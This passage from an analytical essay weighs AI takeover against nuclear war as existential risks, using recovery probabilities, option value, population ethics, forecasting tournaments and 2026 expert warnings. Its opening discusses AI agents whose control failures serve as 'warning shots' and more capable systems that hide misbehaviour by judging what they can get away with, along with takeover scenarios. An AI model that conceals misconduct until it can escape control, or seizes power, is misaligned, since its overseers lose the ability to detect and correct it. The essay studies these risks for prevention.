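Carlsmith calls incidents like the one in July "warning shots" and expects weaker systems to produce them first, because weaker systems are worse at judging what they can get away with. By the same reasoning, incidents could become rarer as systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer. People might take the lack of incidents as proof that they had solved the problem.

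Noticing a problem is easier than fixing it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about global warming by the 1980s, yet emissions kept rising. But accidents at nuclear power stations led several countries to build fewer reactors, and governments have largely held back from human cloning. Carlsmith makes these comparisons and concludes that correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but that nobody should count on it.

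Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that experience with weak systems will help much, because an AI that people can safely test is, by definition, one that could not have killed them. The first system able to kill them would therefore operate in conditions nobody had tested. Kraus replies that this assumes a sharp break between the two kinds of system. If capabilities grow in smaller steps, developers could learn something from each generation about the next. Even then, people would have to avoid an irrecoverable disaster at every step.

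### Completed takeovers and other AI disasters

If a "completed" takeover means one that humans could no longer undo, it is irreversible almost by definition. The important question is then how many AI disasters would get that far. A failed attempt might ruin power grids and supply chains and kill many people before anyone stopped it. The survivors would be in much the same position as survivors of a war, and the evidence about rebuilding would apply to them too.

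Sienicki and Sienicki set out the accounting. If *r* is the chance of recovering after an AI catastrophe, then:

chance of a permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − *r*) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

The last term covers gradual disempowerment, in which people could permanently lose their influence without any disaster to recover from. Leaving this term out would understate the risk from AI, while counting every AI disaster as permanent would overstate it.

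They also warn that *r* can be misleading when safety improves. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe that people could recover from and a 2% chance of one they couldn't, so *r* is 80%. New safeguards then cut the first figure to 2% and the second to 1.5%. This lowers *r* to 57%, even though the danger of a permanent loss has fallen by a quarter. A low *r* for AI could therefore partly mean that people had become good at preventing the less serious catastrophes.

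### No past takeover to study

Historians can compare hundreds of wars and dozens of collapses. None was as bad as a large nuclear war would be, but they provide some basis for an estimate. There are no cases of AI takeover. The July incident and others like it were failures of control, but people recovered from them, and none of the agents involved had decisive power over anything.

The usual substitute is an analogy with other species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on human decisions. The most obvious explanation is that people are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in shaping human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and how much power to give them.

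The claim that people would probably never recover from a takeover therefore rests on reasoning about what goals such systems would have and what they could do. This reasoning is strongest for a system that has long-term goals, faces no serious rival and no longer needs human labour, and much weaker for one that still relies on people to keep the power on. Future incidents may show how dependent AI systems remain and how well people can stop them. But they will mostly provide evidence about failed attempts, because people could no longer use what they learned from a permanent takeover to prevent it.

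## Why might a loss that cannot be undone count for more?

Ranking an AI takeover above a nuclear war also depends on the claim that a loss counts for more when nobody can ever undo it. Some people defend this claim by arguing that a permanent loss is larger, because it includes everything the future would have held. Some want to keep choices open while they are still learning. Others think irreversible harm calls for special caution in its own right. The argument from size depends more than the other two on how much the distant future matters.

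### The rest of history

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he considered the difference between the two wars far greater. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its possible history is still ahead.

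Parfit expected two very different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would mourn all the happy lives that never happened. Others care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

The comparison depends on what happens after the first war. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about Parfit's example, writes that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". Suppose that the value of the long-term future is *F*, that it dwarfs everything else at stake, and that *r* is the chance of recovery after the 99% war. Leaving aside any lasting damage, then:

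cost of killing the first 99% ≈ (1 − *r*) × *F*

extra cost of killing the last 1% ≈ *r* × *F*

If *r* is 90%, killing the last 1% is about nine times as bad as killing the other 99%. If *r* is 50%, the two are equally bad. If *r* is lower than 50%, the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, as most people supposed. So even someone who accepts Parfit's view of the future should agree with his answer only if recovery is more likely than not.

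Bostrom extended this reasoning from extinction to every kind of existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi trace the idea to a 2003 essay in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for certain utilitarians. He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says that anyone acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

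Maxipok applies to an AI takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless, a case Parfit's comparison does not cover. Taken literally, the rule is also harsh, because a nuclear war that killed billions would count for nothing if civilisation were certain to recover.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

A person can have good reason to avoid an irreversible step without knowing whether it would turn out badly. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to clear an ancient forest. They showed that waiting can be the better choice while information is still coming in, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

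The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the result with a choice over two periods. In a version with invented numbers, cleared land is worth 60 in each period, and the forest is worth 30 in the first. By the second period, scientists will have found out whether the forest contains valuable species. There is a 40% chance that it does, in which case it is worth 160 in that period, and a 60% chance that it does not, in which case it is worth 10.

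| Decision today | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 60 | 120 |
| Keep the forest for good | 30 + 40% of 160 + 60% of 10 | 100 |
| Wait, then keep it or clear it | 30 + 40% of 160 + 60% of 60 | 130 |

Waiting is the best choice because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Economists call the gain of 10 over the next-best choice quasi-option value. Someone who compared only the first two rows would clear the forest instead.

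That gain depends on clearing being irreversible. If the owner could restore the forest perfectly at no cost, the best plan would be to clear it now and restore it if it proved valuable. That plan would be worth 160, so the owner would have no reason to wait. The owner would also have no reason to wait if they could not learn anything in the meantime.

Few economists have measured how large this effect is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

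Developers who are unsure whether they can control a very powerful AI system are in a position like that of the forest's owner. If they wait, they can still build the system later, but if they build it and it takes over, they cannot go back. This argument would apply even if only the next few decades mattered.

Option value also favours preventing a nuclear war. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, reversibility is a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it if they tried. If survivors took centuries to rebuild, many generations would have no say over choices that need an industrial civilisation, such as how to develop AI. For them, the war would be effectively irreversible. It would also destroy many of the universities, laboratories and governments that people rely on to learn from experience,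 so delaying those choices might not improve them.

But waiting can also do harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but warming may be irreversible too. A long delay in developing AI might postpone medical treatments, and nobody could bring back the people who died in the meantime. Option value is a reason to give something up for time to learn, but it doesn't justify unlimited delay.

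### Should irreversible harm have a rule of its own?

Environmental law often treats irreversible harm as a special category. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing "serious or irreversible damage" should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) called one version of this idea the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later.

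But Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, also showed how hard it is to say which harms are irreversible. Time runs in only one direction, so in a sense every loss is permanent, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible in a more ordinary sense, but it hardly calls for a special principle. Every option in a decision may also cause irreversible harm. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which could do irreversible harm too.

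Sunstein concludes that people who worry about irreversibility usually have one of two things in mind. One is option value. In Sunstein (2018), *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the principle again means paying a premium to stay flexible while new information arrives. The other is the loss of something unique. If tigers died out, no sum of money would make up for the loss, because people don't value tigers in the way they value money. Sunstein thinks decision-makers should recognise what kind of thing they might lose, but he does not think uniqueness points to any particular policy.

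A rule against irreversible harm therefore helps little in ranking nuclear war against AI takeover. Everyone killed in a nuclear war would be gone for good, and whole languages and communities might be too. Human extinction would be a unique loss on a much larger scale, and losing all control over the future might be another. But we can't call those losses worse without judging how much they include, which leads back to the argument from size.

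### Are most futures either excellent or worthless?

Maxipok makes the most sense if the long-term future will almost certainly turn out either very good or nearly worthless. Then the only way to improve that future much is to make the good outcome more likely. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it.

They give the example of a world in which small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to nothing, but its authoritarian rule would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. If the future is worth 100 without that government, then:

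change in expected value = 1% × 100 − 100% × 5 = −4

The first term is the gain from avoiding extinction, and the second is the loss from living in a worse society. Under Maxipok, governments should accept this trade-off, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

A single example doesn't refute a rule of thumb, and this one depends on its figures. If the government reduced the value of the future by only 0.5%, creating it would be the right choice. What matters more is whether large but partial losses are common, and MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments that they are not:

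- Any reasonably good civilisation might gradually improve until it was close to the best possible. They reply that a dictator who never died might discover what was good and not care, or might avoid finding out.
- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most happy societies come close to it. They reply that there seems to be no matching limit to how bad a future can be, which leaves a wide range of terrible ones.
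- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, making every other future almost worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space. If only one group, with a third of the resources, used them in the best way, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

They also think that some values, institutions or division of power could become locked in during this century, and consider this at least as likely as extinction. If so, partial losses could last as long as complete ones.

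This is a strong case against treating every outcome that avoids existential catastrophe as equally good, but it is compatible with giving extra weight to permanent losses. MacAskill and Assadi care about partial losses because they might last forever, and they still think reducing existential risk is important. They would widen the priority to include any decision that changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If a nuclear war would leave a rebuilt civilisation permanently 5% worse, reducing the chance of that war by two percentage points would meet their standard.

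### What if the danger never ends?

*High risk, low reward*, the paper behind Thorstad's blog post, questions whether the future is as valuable as Parfit's billion years suggest. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also believe that the risk is very high. Thorstad argues that this belief is hard to reconcile with such a valuable future, because a civilisation that faces great danger in every century probably won't last long.

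The argument starts from a simple model that Ord devised. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same chance of extinction, *q*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much. Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries. They add *f* × *q* to the chance of getting through the century. Getting through it is worth *v* ÷ *q*, which covers this century and the expected value of those that follow. So the benefit is:

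*f* × *q* × (*v* ÷ *q*) = *f* × *v*

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the starting level of risk cancels out.

Thorstad then assumes that later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people live in them and live longer. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

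| Value of the *n*th century from now | 20% risk a century | 2% risk a century | 0.2% risk a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *n* times today's | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| *n*² times today's | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Growth makes survival more valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. When the risk is high, even a lasting improvement in safety is worth surprisingly little. If the risk is 20% per century and there is no growth, cutting it to 18% in every century adds about five-ninths of the value of one century.

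Thorstad thinks the best reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 20 centuries, 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, the benefit falls to about eight centuries. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that the risk will fall this way.

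*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that nobody should be nearly certain that risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that no other disaster strikes before people reach it. These odds would reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe about a hundredfold, but that value would still be very large if the future could contain trillions of trillions of people. A commenter objected that the case for reducing risk then needs the extra assumption that some powerful technology will remove nearly all other dangers if people handle it well.

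The reply's arithmetic is sound, because the safest possible futures contribute most of the expected value. But if those futures are very unlikely, the conclusion depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and many people reasonably hesitate to let such chances decide everything. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another response to Thorstad, the chance is not tiny. The paper quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

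Permanence still adds some weight even if Thorstad is right. With a constant 20% risk a century, losing the whole future is five times as bad as losing this century alone, compared with ten million times as bad if the future held a billion safe years. At the 20% risk, a nuclear war that killed most people alive would be bad on a similar scale to extinction, even if civilisation was sure to recover.

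### Counting only people alive today

Other critics deny that people who might never be born should count at all. If only people alive now or soon to be born matter, Parfit's ranking is reversed. Out of eight billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars.

On this view, only people alive today count, and a recovery that takes 300 years would help none of them. A takeover that killed everyone would still be slightly worse than the war that killed 99% of people, but a takeover that left people comfortable and powerless might be much less bad. Permanence would matter only as far as it affected people alive today. Many of them care about what will outlast them, such as their families, cultures and unfinished work, and they would lose something if all of it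 were going to end.

Excluding everyone who doesn't yet exist is hard to defend. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. None of them was alive when the technician neglected it, but it seems absurd to conclude that their deaths don't matter.

A more careful version of the view distinguishes extinction from the leak in Parfit's example. The leak made people's lives worse, because the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and someone might say that this harms nobody. But nearly every large event changes who is born. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2021) points out that major changes in energy and social policy would change who is conceived, and that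 after a century most of the population would probably be different people.

A nuclear war would have the same effect. The children born in its aftermath would not have existed without it. If their lives were hard but worth living, their hardship would not count against the war on a view that considers only harm to particular people. McMahan (1986) had earlier criticised a way of judging nuclear deterrence for leaving out future generations.

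Parfit concluded that people need a principle for weighing how good lives are and how many there are, regardless of who lives them. But he admitted he had not found one that avoided every unacceptable result. So it is reasonable to give future people substantial weight while remaining unsure how bad it would be if they never existed. That uncertainty weakens the argument from size more for extinction than for a takeover with survivors, because a takeover could also make life worse for billions of people who did exist.

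### Discounting the future

Economists usually give less weight to later benefits, partly because people may be richer in future, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Some go further and discount well-being itself just because it comes later. At 1% a year, the death of one of the technician's victims 200 years from now counts about a seventh as much as a death today, and at 3% about 1/370th as much. It is hard to see why the date alone should matter so much.

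A better reason to discount the future is that there might be nobody left to benefit. The economist Nicholas Stern used a 0.1% annual chance of extinction for this purpose. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds Stern's rate and a tenth of it equally believable should average the chances of survival they imply, not the rates themselves. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at a tenth of it. The average is about 18%, which corresponds to a steady risk of only 0.017% a year. Averaging the rates would give 0.055% a year and a 0.4% chance of lasting that long, which would discount the distant future far too heavily.

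Discounting well-being itself has a greater effect on the case for giving permanent losses more weight. At 1% a year, all future years together are worth only about 100 years at today's value, so the loss of a billion years is no longer overwhelming. How soon a civilisation recovers also becomes more important than whether it ever does. A civilisation that recovered all at once after 50 years would keep about 61% of the future's discounted value. If it recovered after 500 years, it would keep less than 1%, so the collapse would be almost as bad as a permanent one.

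## How far should the record of recovery move the ranking?

Japan's bombed cities filled up again, and Europe eventually regained the population it had lost to the Black Death. If these recoveries would have happened even in a world where humanity could never recover from a nuclear war, they are poor evidence that it could.

### What one recovered city is worth

Suppose that humanity either would or would not recover from a large nuclear war, and that nobody knows which. Let *r* be the chance that it would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence, gives:

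new *r* = (*r* × *a*) ÷ [*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*]

Here *a* is the probability of seeing the evidence if humanity would recover from the war, and *b* is the probability of seeing it if humanity would not.

Take someone who starts with *r* at 80% and then learns that a bombed city regained its population while the rest of its country was still standing. If humanity could recover from a nuclear war, a city like that would almost certainly recover too, so let *a* be 0.95. But the city would probably recover even if humanity could not, because people and materials could come from the next province. Let *b* be 0.85. Then:

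(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.76 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 82%

The city's recovery raised *r* by two percentage points. Evidence three times as likely under recovery as under no recovery would have raised it to about 92%. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so a very common kind of recovery can still provide almost no evidence.

| Starting *r* | After the city (ratio 1.12) | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
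|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 75% | 91% |
| 80% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 98% | 99.5% |

Raising *r* from 80% to 99% would take evidence about 25 times as likely if recovery happens as if it doesn't. The starting 80% also has to leave out that evidence. Most people who put *r* at 80% have already heard about Hiroshima, and they would count it twice if they raised their estimate again after reading about it here.

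The ratio for a recovered city is low partly because a city's recovery demonstrates only a small part of what humanity would have to do. Suppose there is a 99% chance that enough people survive the war and the famine, a 97% chance that their descendants repopulate the world, a 90% chance that they restore industry, and a 93% chance that they are then free to direct it. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, *r* is the product of the four, or about 80%. Perfect evidence that people would survive and repopulate the world would raise *r* only to 84%, because most of the doubt is about whether they would restore industry and be free to direct it.

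### Why 303 cities are not 303 tests

As evidence about recovery, the 303 cities in Davis and Weinstein's study are closer to one test than to 303. They shared one war, one government and one long peace, so whatever helped one of them recover probably helped the others. Updating separately for each city would therefore overstate the evidence. If each city had a ratio of 1.12, ten would together count about as much as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, and all 303 would multiply the odds of recovery by about 400 trillion, which is absurd.

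The number of independent cases limits what even a perfect record of recovery could show. If the true rate of failure to recover were *f*, the chance of *n* recoveries in a row would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that fits a perfect record reasonably well. That rate is 45% with five cases and 14% with 20, and it falls to 1% only with about 300. History includes perhaps five disasters that ruined a continent or a large part of one, and the record isn't perfect, since the Aztec and Inca states never came back.

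The record probably also overstates how often societies recover. Economists can measure a country's recovery only if somebody kept its accounts, and a society that vanished leaves fewer documents than one that revived. Imagine that 100 societies collapsed and half of them recovered. If historians know about 45 of the successes and only 15 of the failures, the recovery rate will appear to be 75%.

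A more extreme version of this problem arises with disasters that leave no one alive to look back on them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of asteroids or supervolcanoes from the past will therefore underestimate the risk of those that kill all observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts that we could never find such an event in our own past but denies that this biases the estimates. The dispute bears on the broad argument that humanity has survived everything so far. It matters much less for regional collapses, because neighbours can describe a region that never recovers and archaeologists can dig up its ruins.

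### Beyond the worst case on record

A larger difficulty is that a big nuclear war would do more damage than any disaster in the record. Kahn's 1960 table has no level of damage that rules out recovery, while the 1979 study for Congress implies that there is one. Suppose this threshold is the loss of 70% of the world's people and most of its heavy industry. No past disaster went that far, so both theories fit every known recovery equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and it would stay at 1 even if another hundred bombed cities recovered.

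A person's estimate of *r* then depends heavily on how plausible they find a threshold for other reasons, such as how much modern farms rely on fuel and spare parts. Someone might give the threshold theory a 20% chance, and put *r* at 30% if it is right and 97% if it is wrong. Their overall estimate is then 20% × 30% + 80% × 97%, or about 84%.

So how much should the whole record count for? The ratios below are judgements, and other people would choose different ones.

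| Evidence | Ratio of *a* to *b* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bombed cities regained their share of the population | 1.1 | They could draw on an intact country |
| Industrial countries returned to their old growth path after 1945 | 1.2 | Whole economies recovered, but with trade and an undamaged United States |
| Europe's population regrew after the Black Death | 1.6 | A continent did this largely by itself, but its tools, buildings and most of its skills had survived |
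| Greece and Britain relearned lost crafts from their neighbours | 0.9 | Reinvention at home would have been more encouraging |

These multiply to about 1.9, which would raise an estimate of *r* from 55% to 70%, from 80% to 88%, or from 95% to 97%. The record of recovery therefore justifies a moderate increase in confidence, and a range for *r* of roughly 70% to 97% seems reasonable afterwards. That range includes MacAskill's estimates of 90% and 95%, but also much more pessimistic ones.

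### From the chance of recovery to a ranking

A simple formula shows what a change in *r* does to the comparison with AI. Let *p* be the probability of the event and *d* the lasting damage. Then:

expected long-term loss = *p* × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *d*]

The loss is a percentage of the value of the long-term future. It is 100% if civilisation never recovers and only *d* if it does.

In an invented example, the chance of a large nuclear war is 10%, the chance of an AI takeover is 5%, 90% of takeovers are permanent, and recovery leaves no lasting damage. AI's expected loss is 5% × 90%, or 4.5%. If *r* is 90%, the expected loss from nuclear war is 10% × 10%, or 1%. AI's expected loss is therefore 4.5 times as large, even though nuclear war is twice as likely. The next table varies *r* for nuclear war and shows what happens if a recovered civilisation is permanently 5% worse.

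| *r* for nuclear war | Leader with no lasting damage | Leader with 5% lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear war, 1.1 to 1 | nuclear war, 1.2 to 1 |
| 55% | neither | nuclear war, 1.1 to 1 |
| 80% | AI, 2.3 to 1 | AI, 1.9 to 1 |
| 90% | AI, 4.5 to 1 | AI, 3.1 to 1 |
| 99% | AI, 45 to 1 | AI, 7.6 to 1 |

Assuming no lasting damage, AI ranks above nuclear catastrophe only if *r* is above 55%. Its lead then grows faster as *r* approaches 100%. Raising *r* from 55% to 64% takes AI from a tie to a lead of 1.25 to 1, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the lead by ten, because the chance that recovery fails drops from 10% to 1%.

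This is a problem for anyone who relies on the historical record, because AI's lead is most sensitive to *r* where the record is least able to establish its value. Evidence as strong as that from the single bombed city raises the lead from about 2.3 to 2.5, and evidence with a ratio of 3 raises it to 5.9. A handful of past disasters could not justify the confidence needed for a lead of 45 to 1.

Lasting damage also limits AI's lead over nuclear war. If a rebuilt civilisation would be 5% worse forever, the risk of nuclear war would still reduce the future's expected value by 0.5% even if recovery were certain, so AI could lead by at most 9 to 1. Assuming the same damage after a failed takeover barely changes this limit, since only a tenth of takeovers end in recovery. People who are very confident about recovery should therefore focus more on how good the recovered world would be.

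### When the other inputs change

The 5% chance of a takeover was invented too. Changing it moves the break-even point a long way:

break-even *r* = 1 − (AI's expected loss ÷ probability of nuclear war)

| Chance of an AI takeover | Break-even *r* with no lasting damage | Break-even *r* with 5% lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.1% | nuclear war always leads |
| 1% | 91% | 96% |
| 5% | 55% | 58% |
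| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | AI always leads | AI always leads |

AI leads only when *r* is above the break-even point. If a takeover has a 0.1% chance, nuclear war leads by 11 to 1 with *r* at 90%, and still leads slightly at 99%. If a takeover has a 20% chance, AI leads even if nobody ever recovers from a nuclear war, because a permanent takeover is more likely than the war.

The ranking also depends on the share of takeovers that are permanent. If that share were 50% instead of 90%, AI's expected loss in the original example would fall to 2.5%, and the break-even point would rise from 55% to 75%. A share of 50% could easily be right for a takeover that happened while AI systems still needed people to run power stations and chip factories.

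Another mistake is to combine the probability of one kind of nuclear war with the chance of recovery from another. Suppose the 10% consists of a 9% chance of smaller wars, from which humanity has a 99.5% chance of recovering, and a 1% chance of an all-out war, from which it has an 80% chance. The chance of a war from which humanity never recovers is then 0.045% for the smaller wars and 0.2% for the all-out war. The all-out war makes up a tenth of the probability of war but about four-fifths of the risk of never recovering. The *r* that matters most is therefore the one for the very worst wars, which are the least like anything in the historical record.

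These figures count only the long-term future. People who count only those alive today can largely ignore *r*. For them, a 10% chance of a war that kills 60% of people means expected deaths of 6% of humanity, while a 5% chance of a takeover that kills everyone means 5%, so nuclear war ranks slightly higher. If the takeover killed only half of humanity, the gap would widen to 6% against 2.5%. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still rank the risks in opposite orders, depending on whose lives they count.

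### What forecasters said before 2023

Ord's 2020 estimates of the risk over a century, 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, already account for the chance of recovery. Later writers sometimes miss this. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), for example, presents them as chances of human extinction, although Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader.

If the chance of a nuclear war that kills a large share of humanity is 8% over the century, Ord's 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war implies that *r* is almost 99%. If *r* were 90%, the nuclear risk would be 0.8%, and Ord's AI risk would be 12.5 times as large instead of 100 times. If *r* were 70%, it would be about four times as large. The commenter who complained that Ord's gap depends on people surviving a nuclear war was right about the size of the gap, but no plausible value of *r* would rank nuclear war above AI.

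The 8% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In teams, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, tried to change each other's minds, mostly without success. In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

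| Median forecast for 2100 | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe, experts in each field | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts in each field | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from a nuclear catastrophe. Their order flips for the same reason as in the invented example. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe is only a rough guide to what anyone believed, but it suggests that superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe about a 2% chance of ending in extinction, and nuclear experts about 7%. For AI, the figures are 18% and 25%.

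Those nuclear figures also put an upper limit on *r*, because a world without people cannot recover. The superforecasters' numbers imply an *r* of at most 98%, and the nuclear experts' imply at most 93%. The tournament did not cover whether survivors would rebuild industry, and the true values must be lower if some never would. It also did not cover AI takeovers that leave people alive but powerless, so the AI figures are incomplete too.

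Forecasters seem to disagree more about what happens after a disaster than about the disaster itself. The experts and superforecasters differed by only a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe but by more than a factor of seven on nuclear extinction. The institute suggests that they disagreed more about how bad nuclear winter would be than about whether a war would happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) found a similar pattern when it used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the dangers of new technology. The yearly risk of death it derived from the experts' forecasts was 18 times the superforecasters' figure, and the yearly risk of extinction was 143 times as high.

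### How well have those forecasts held up?

The tournament's AI forecasts now look dated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions whose answers were known. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of just under 10%, and the experts about 25%.

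The people who did best on these questions disagreed about extinction, and the institute found no meaningful link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Still, someone who expected little progress in AI had an obvious reason to expect little danger from it. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, to about 1%, when the organisers asked them to assume that AI would match people at most work, or transform the economy, by 2070.

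Nuclear forecasts have changed less. Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance. A war of that size could leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so anyone who uses the 5% in the formula should pair it with a very high *r*.

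These estimates are uncertain too. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and no nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity. Some of the tournament's forecasters started from a historical rate of zero and others from one or two uses in 77 years, and one team noted that this choice could change the answer tenfold or more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, describes how eight forecasters with excellent records estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

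Such extremes reflect individual views more than informed opinion as a whole, and estimates of AI risk vary even more widely. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Wording also affects the estimates. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, the median estimate of total extinction risk fell roughly a millionfold.

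### The warnings of 2026

Recent statements about AI are much more alarming. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders and researchers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is tiny rarely work on reducing it, so this group was likely to give high estimates. In September, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

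Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would be in charge in the way humans are today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people might well die, but that even if they didn't, a takeover would end human self-determination.

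A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

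*r* hardly matters next to a number like that. Williams and colleagues convert the 2022 tournament's expert forecast for a nuclear catastrophe into about 0.11% a year, and Christiano's 10% is about 90 times higher. Suppose someone gave his figure only a 1-in-20 chance of being right, assumed the risk was otherwise zero, and thought only half of such takeovers would be permanent. They would still get a 0.25% chance of a permanent loss in the next year. That is more than twice the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, so AI would rank higher even if humanity could never recover from one.

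That calculation is somewhat suspect because it lets one person's forecast dominate the answer even after a heavy discount. Anyone could do the same with an alarming forecast about nuclear war. Christiano has unusual expertise, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers. Within a year or so we will know whether one has happened, but we still won't know how likely it was.

### Which uncertainty matters more?

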